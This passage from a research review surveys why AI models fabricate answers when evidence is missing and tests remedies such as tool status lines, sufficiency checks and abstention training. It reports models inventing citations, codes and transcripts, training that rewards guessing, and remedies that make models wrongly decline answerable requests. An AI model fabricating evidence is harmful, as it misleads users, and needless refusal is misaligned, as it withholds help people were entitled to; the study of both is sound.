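Naboulsi tested whether models fabricate more when asked for evidence that might not exist. Asking for at least two citations raised the post-trained models' estimated fabrication rate from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so extra length can't explain most of the effect.

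Three of the four pretrained models Naboulsi tested fabricated less when asked for citations, but the fabrication rate of the fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%. He doesn't know why. If post-training teaches models to do what users ask, they will produce citations when asked, whether or not they have learned any real ones. This would explain the main result even if training didn't reward guessing.

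Presupposition in the request can't be the only cause, because Whisper writes words for recordings without speech even though nobody asks it a question. But most of its training recordings presumably contained speech, so training may have led it to assume that speech is present, as a request might. If so, the fourth explanation is hard to separate from the third.

### Errors from limited memory

Models can also get facts wrong when the question is perfectly clear and the answer was in their training data. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, show how this can follow from limited memory. They imagine N questions, each with K equally likely answers. A model sees the answers to M of them, stores what it has learned in B bits and must then answer all N. Its error rate satisfies

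error rate ≥ (M/N) × d(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first term covers answers that the model saw but couldn't store exactly. The second covers questions whose answers it never saw, where it can only guess. The function d gives the lowest possible error rate for a given number of bits per fact.

Suppose there are 100 questions with ten possible answers each, and the model has seen 80 of the answers. Storing one answer exactly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, but the model can store only 160 bits, or 2 per answer. It will then be wrong on at least 19% of the questions whose answers it has seen, and on at least about 33% of all the questions. With enough memory, the overall minimum would be 18%, all from the 20 questions whose answers it never saw.

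The researchers tested the idea by teaching random facts to Qwen3-8B through a small set of added weights. The more facts they taught it, the more errors it made on them. A larger set of added weights let it learn more facts before its errors increased.

Memory limits are a separate source of error because they don't depend on the prompt lacking information. They also don't explain why a model answers instead of abstaining, since the models in this theory have to answer. If the codes are drawn at random, memory of the training data doesn't affect the answers, and the error rate when the prompt contains the code is a baseline for how often the model misreads its input.

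### An experiment that crosses signal, marking and reward

One experiment could test all four explanations by varying how much signal the input carries, whether the prompt marks the answer as missing, and the reward for abstaining.

The experimenter makes two copies of one model and trains both further on ordinary factual questions that involve no missing documents. One copy gets a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so guessing never lowers its score. The other also loses three points for a wrong answer, so answering raises its expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

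Both copies then answer questions about the front-door codes of made-up buildings. The experimenter draws the codes at random and writes leaflets of about the same length, each with a list of ten four-digit numbers:

| Signal | What the leaflet lists | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Ten door codes, each labelled with its door | 100% |
| Partial | The same ten codes without labels | 10% |
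| None | Ten telephone extensions | 0.01% |

Half of the prompts include an extra line that accurately indicates whether the leaflet identifies the front-door code. Combining the presence or absence of this line with three levels of signal and two of reward gives twelve conditions. With 400 questions per condition, the 95% confidence interval for each fabrication rate would extend at most about 5 percentage points either way.

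Two additions would help separate the third and fourth explanations. A third copy of the model could train on leaflets that lack the answer, with "The leaflet doesn't say" as the target. Some prompts could also ask "Does the leaflet give the front-door code, and if so, what is it?" This wording removes the presupposition that the code is there without revealing whether it is, whereas the extra line removes the presupposition and also reveals whether the code is there.

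| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior fills the gap | With no signal, made-up codes match those the model gives without a leaflet | Most made-up codes are telephone extensions from the leaflet |
| Training rewards guessing | The copy that lost points for errors fabricates much less | The two copies fabricate equally often |
| Training never shows missing evidence | The third copy fabricates much less than the other two | The third copy fabricates as often as the others |
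| The request presupposes evidence | The neutral question leads to much less fabrication | The wording makes no difference |

The partial condition would also test whether fabrication peaks when the input still looks like evidence. A model might give one of the unlabelled codes as the front-door code more readily than it would give a telephone extension.

Existing studies fill some of these cells, although they used different models and tasks. A dash means that none of the studies discussed so far fills the cell.

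| Signal and marking | Ordinary conditions | Abstaining encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| None, unmarked | Asadi and colleagues (missing images); Chandradevan and colleagues (irrelevant search results) | Naboulsi (works that don't exist); OpenAI (GPT-5 and missing charts) |
| None, marked | Sethi and colleagues (tool errors); Chandradevan and colleagues (search tool that reports failure) | OpenAI (GPT-5 and browsing errors) |
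| Partial, unmarked | Joren and colleagues (insufficient documents) | – |
| Partial, marked | – | – |
| Full, unmarked | Joren and colleagues (sufficient documents) | – |
| Full, marked | – | – |

The right-hand column is weaker than it looks, because none of these studies changed only the reward. Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of all replies that contained a citation fell from 68% to 32%, but this shows the effect of an instruction rather than of a reward in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with both rewards for admitting failure and many examples of missing evidence, so the improvement fits the second and third explanations equally well.

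Marking is also hard to isolate in the image studies, because Asadi and colleagues combined it with an instruction to guess.

If twelve cells are too many, the four without signal would be the most useful. Suppose the copy that lost points for errors abstains when the prompt marks the gap, but makes up codes as often as the other copy when it doesn't. The penalty would then have taught it to abstain when the gap is marked, and its remaining fabrications would come from failing to detect unmarked gaps. If it abstains equally often with and without the marking, it can evidently detect the gap unaided. The other copy's fabrications would then be better explained by its reward than by an inability to detect that the code was missing.

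## Getting a model to report that evidence is missing

The easiest remedies for fabrication change the prompt or the software around the model. Adding a separate program to check the evidence takes more work, and training the model on examples with missing evidence requires access to its weights, which the developers of most leading models do not release. Any of these remedies can also make a model decline questions it could have answered, so a builder has to count both fabrications and unnecessary refusals.

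### Marking the absence

Sethi and colleagues found almost no fabrication when a tool reported an error, so an obvious first step is to report silent failures as errors. Software between the tool and the model could look for empty fields, placeholders and garbled values, then change the result's status from "ok" to "error". The researchers suggest this but haven't tested it. The software would only catch failures that a program can recognise. If a hospital database returned another patient's haemoglobin value, it would probably miss the error.

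One tested instruction requires the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answers, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool hasn't returned a usable value. Adding this instruction to the deployment prompt cut dishonest replies from 97 out of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%).

Two other instructions also told the model to check the result, but gave it nothing to write in place of an answer. With these, 4.51% and 6.54% of replies were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. That may be right, but their status instruction also lists errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape, which covers six of the benchmark's eight types of failure. The instruction might work less well on failures it doesn't list.

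Adding the instruction to the standard prompts of three agent toolkits had a smaller effect, but it still reduced dishonest replies from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

A simple program can also read the status line. More than 99% of the replies marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of those without a status line were fabrications, so a developer could hold back any reply that lacks one.

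The line adds only a few tokens, but its effect when tools return usable results is unknown, because every tool result in the benchmark was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Before relying on the line, a builder should test it with tools that work.

#### When the tool doesn't know it failed

A search tool is harder to fix, because it usually can't detect that its results lack the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues had deleted the answers themselves, so they could make the tool report a failure exactly when the answer was missing. On the 257 unanswerable questions in one set, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained 34.2% of the time when the message only explained the failure, and 69.6% of the time when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". Wrong answers fell from 37.4% to 16.7%, but right answers from memory also fell, from 17.1%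 to 9.3%.

The researchers then tried triggers that a real search tool could use. The simplest uses the search engine's relevance scores to predict whether a search has succeeded. They set it to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of answerable questions, and with Qwen3-8B it caught only 16% of the unanswerable ones in the same set. A language model that judged the passages caught 61%, but it also blocked searches for 28% of the answerable questions. Since Qwen3-8B nearly always abstains when the tool reports a failure, most of those false alarms would keep the user from getting an answer.

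### Checking the evidence before answering

For documents, the simplest check is to have a second model decide whether they are sufficient, and to abstain if they aren't. Joren and colleagues advise against this because models can often answer correctly even with insufficient documents. They combine the check with the main model's confidence:

1. A small model reads the documents in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels them sufficient if any one chunk is.
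2. The main model estimates how likely its answer is to be right.
3. A simple formula, fitted to earlier examples, turns the label and the estimate into a risk of hallucination. If the risk is above a threshold, the system abstains.

The builder sets the threshold, so a medical service can choose to answer fewer questions more accurately. Adding the label raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% in many cases, compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain was for Gemma 2 27B on one set of questions, but the model gained nothing on a harder set, where it was right only 18.4% of the time. The label can be wrong when an answer needs one fact from each of two chunks, because the small model judges each chunk separately.

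#### A fixed rule

Chlon and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by letting the model answer if the available information is at least equal to the "bits to trust", the minimum needed for a target level of confidence. They estimate both quantities by asking the same question several times with the evidence in different orders.

The 528-question test mentioned earlier applied this rule to a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The hallucination rate was 0.0–0.7%, and the model abstained on about 24% of the questions (95% confidence interval 20.6–27.9%).

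However, the test had an unusual advantage because the rule used the answer key to calculate the available information, which was −ln p(right answer) averaged over six orders of the evidence. In ordinary use, a database, a set of rules or another reliable checker would have to supply the right answer or check a draft. This makes sense for computer code, which a program can test, but not for most questions that people ask a chatbot.

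The formula can also give strange results. Suppose the target is 95% and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 in all six orders. The information available is −ln 0.10, or 2.30 nats, and the bits to trust come to 1.99, so under the rule the model answers even though it is probably wrong. If the probability is 0.90 in five orders and 0.10 in the sixth, the information available falls to 0.47 nats. The bits to trust are still 1.99, because they depend on the lowest probability, so the model abstains. With an answer key, the rule seems to respond mainly to disagreement between the orders. This is hard to reconcile with a hallucination rate near zero, although it might help explain why almost one in five of the model's attempted answers was wrong.

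#### Comparing the image with the question

Miah and colleagues built a detector that checks whether an image is relevant to a question about it. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to compare the question with small patches of the image at each of CLIP's layers. If the image is relevant, some patches should match the question increasingly well in the later layers. If the match stays weak, the system can decline to answer without running the main model.

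The detector let through 10% of the unsuitable images. With the plain prompt, the 14 models had given answers for between 76% and 100% of them. However, in one large collection, the detector did no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from another patient's.

It also rejected many suitable images. It made errors on 16.5% of images when sorting them into related, unrelated and blank. Unsuitable images it accepted account for 7.5 percentage points of that. Most of the other 9 points must be suitable images it rejected, because it hardly ever misjudged a blank one. Only a quarter of the images were suitable, so it may have rejected as many as 36% of the suitable ones.

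### Training on missing images

Training can teach the model itself to report missing evidence. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed and colleagues showed the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, with a black rectangle, with a wrong image from the same subject area and with one from a different area. The model learned to answer in the first case and to say what was wrong with the image in the other three. In an earlier stage, they had trained one part of the model, which passes on visual information, to tell right images from wrong ones. That stage didn't help by itself, and it raised one model's mirage rate from 45% to 73%.

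They applied both stages to ten open models in 15 training runs. The mirage rate, here the share of unsuitable images that a model treated as if they supported the question, fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The table shows the average of four runs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown with the question | What the rate measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
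| Wrong image, different subject | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same subject | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Before training, the black rectangle caused the most mirages. That doesn't fit the idea from the Charles Bonnet research that a plainly empty input is safer. However, replies that accurately described a wrong image didn't count as mirages, and a black rectangle gives a model nothing to describe.

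#### Why general refusal training failed

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy to decline in the same words, but on examples that paired the right images with unanswerable questions. This copy produced mirages for 77.3% of the unsuitable images, versus 44.7% for the untrained model on the same test.

In those examples, the question alone presumably showed that the model should decline. The ordinary questions always came with the right image and an answer, so training also taught the model to answer whenever the question looked normal. A copy trained only on right images had a mirage rate of 96.4%. In the successful version, each question appeared both with an answer and with a refusal, so the model had to use the image to choose correctly.

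The model also needed examples of each kind of missing evidence. When the examples included only right images and black rectangles, the model stopped producing mirages for black rectangles but still produced them for 91.6% of wrong images. Randomly chosen wrong images worked just as well as carefully chosen ones.

The training carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left a subject area out of the training, the mirage rate for that area averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for models trained on every area. Training also reduced the effect of an instruction to answer directly, which doubled the untrained model's mirage rate to 89.9% but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

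The same approach may not work as well for documents. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on examples in which they had replaced some of the answers with "I don't know". In one version, they did this only where the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The fine-tuned models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

#### How much good behaviour it costs

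The four Qwen runs differed only in their random seed, but their false abstention rates ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. In an extreme case, one InternVL3-8B run reduced mirages to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of the questions that came with the right image.

A builder can adjust this balance after training by making the first token of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

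Prompting alone made this model decline more answerable questions than training did. When instructed to abstain if necessary, the model had a mirage rate of 7.0% and a false abstention rate of 38.0%. Instructing it to classify the image first almost eliminated mirages, but it then declined 71.4% of the questions it should have answered. The best separate detectors matched the trained model's mirage rate but kept somewhat fewer correct answers.

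### A thousand requests

Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often evidence is missing. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training cut mirages from 45.0% to 9.4% but raised false abstention from 2.6% to 14.8%, averaged over the four runs.

| | 5% lack evidence | 50% lack evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requests without evidence | 50 | 500 |
| Fabrications before and after training | 23 and 5 | 225 and 47 |
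| **Fabrications avoided** | **18** | **178** |
| Requests with evidence | 950 | 500 |
| Wrongly declined before and after training | 25 and 141 | 13 and 74 |
| **Good requests lost** | **116** | **61** |

When 5% of requests lack evidence, the service loses more than six good requests for each fabrication it avoids. That might be acceptable for a hospital, but probably not for an app that identifies garden plants. When 50% lack evidence, the service avoids almost three fabrications for each good request it loses. It loses as many good requests as it avoids fabrications when about a quarter of requests lack evidence. A builder can express this tradeoff as a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

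The random seed matters as much as the method. At 5%, the four runs would each avoid 15 to 20 fabrications, but the number of good requests they would wrongly abstain on ranges from about 9 to 213. It should therefore help to train several copies and compare how often each one wrongly abstains on real requests.

When the trained model declines a request, it doesn't always lose a right answer, since the untrained model got only 47% of these questions right. After training, the model got 49% right on average, because the answers it still gave had improved. A model trained only on correct images is a fairer comparison. On a separate set of questions, that model got 56.2% right, while a model trained on all four kinds of image got 51.8%. Over 950 requests, the second model would give about 42 fewer right answers.

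### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning models often mention that a fact is missing and then carry on to an answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small ones with a reward that penalises the extra reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning that comes after the gap is first mentioned)

An abstention counts as correct if the question is unanswerable. Suppose a model notices in its fifth sentence that the price of the notebooks is missing, writes 15 more sentences and then correctly abstains. Three quarters of its reasoning came after it noticed, so it scores 0.625. If it had abstained after six sentences, it would have scored 0.92.

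The trained models correctly abstained on unanswerable questions more often, by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, and their reasoning was 44% shorter. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Rewarding only correct replies also improved abstention and lowered that accuracy by only 2 points, so the main advantage of the new reward is probably the shorter reasoning. A simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. The largest of the four models had 8 billion parameters, and the method may work differently on much bigger ones.

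### Quieting Whisper

The simplest remedy for invented transcripts is a separate speech detector that removes stretches without speech before Whisper processes the recording. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared this with several alternatives on three collections of everyday sounds. Unmodified Whisper large-v3 produced text for an average of 47% of the clips. Adding the speech detector from the program WhisperX reduced the rate to 5.24%. Deleting common invented phrases from the transcripts helped very little.

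Their own method changes Whisper's activations while it runs. They compared clips where Whisper invented text with clips it correctly left blank, and found a few directions in the activations that separated the two groups. If Whisper gives at least a 5% probability that there is no speech, the software transcribes the recording again with those directions removed. This brought the average down to 4.09% without any training.

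The cost shows up in recordings of people reading audiobooks:

| | Invented text, sounds without speech | Words wrong, clear speech | Words wrong, harder speech | Clear speech discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 0.04% |
| With separate speech detector | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.7% | 0% |
| With directions removed | 4.1% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 2.9% |

On these figures, the speech detector is the better choice because it removes nearly as much invented text and makes the transcripts of real speech more accurate. But Wang and colleagues mention a different detector that correctly classified only 61% of the clips in one collection.

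Wang and colleagues retrained a small part of Whisper instead. Each layer of its decoder has 20 attention heads, which work in parallel and pick out different information. The researchers switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time, and counted how often Whisper still produced text for city sounds. Switching off the three worst together cut the rate from 99.97% to 24.1%, but also made Whisper less accurate on speech.

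They then switched the heads back on and trained only those three, using 105 hours of recordings without speech and blank transcripts. The rate fell to 15.5%, and the error rate on real speech rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they trained the whole decoder on the same recordings, the rate fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 100%. The model had probably learned to output nothing even when there was speech to transcribe, which is an extreme case of false abstention.

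All these tests of real speech used audiobooks. Someone who transcribes interviews with long pauses, where Whisper is more likely to invent text, would need to test the remedies on their own recordings.

### Results on frontier models

Marking the absence of evidence barely affected Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in any of these studies. Even when Chandradevan and colleagues had the search tool suggest answering "unknown", the two models abstained on only 5% to 6% of the 257 unanswerable questions.

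The system prompt line about answering "unknown", described earlier, mostly removed correct answers, which users would want to keep. Opus 5.5's abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 21.4%. Its right answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while answers scored as wrong fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. A builder who wants every answer to come from the documents may be happy to lose the right answers from memory, but about half of the replies were still scored as wrong. Accuracy stayed about the same on questions where the search could find the answer.

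For images, Miah and colleagues compared two methods on three slightly older frontier models. The first is a prompt that tells the model to classify the image before doing anything else. The second is a full system that adds the CLIP detector and a check for blank images to this classification, and it increases response time by only about 6.5%. The last two columns are upper limits, calculated from the reported accuracy in the same way as the 36% for the detector alone.

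| Model | Unsuitable images answered: prompt | Unsuitable images answered: full system | Suitable images rejected: prompt | Suitable images rejected: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 8% | up to 3% | up to 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 9% | up to 2% | up to 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 16% | 9% | up to 2% | up to 21% |

The prompt made these models decline almost no good questions, but a differently worded prompt in the test by Ahmed and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-7B decline most of them. The full system stops more fabrications but may reject a fifth or more of the good images. If 5% of 1,000 requests lacked evidence, using the full system with Opus 4.8 would prevent three or four more fabrications but could reject nearly 200 good requests. With a strong model, it therefore makes sense to try the prompt first and add the detector only if missing images are common.

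The evidence for the other remedies comes from older or smaller models. Sethi and colleagues tested the status line mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Joren and colleagues used models from 2024. Ahmed and colleagues trained open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only a closed model's developer can decide to train it the same way. OpenAI trained GPT-5 in a similar way, which worked well for missing charts, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing charts far more often than GPT-5 did.
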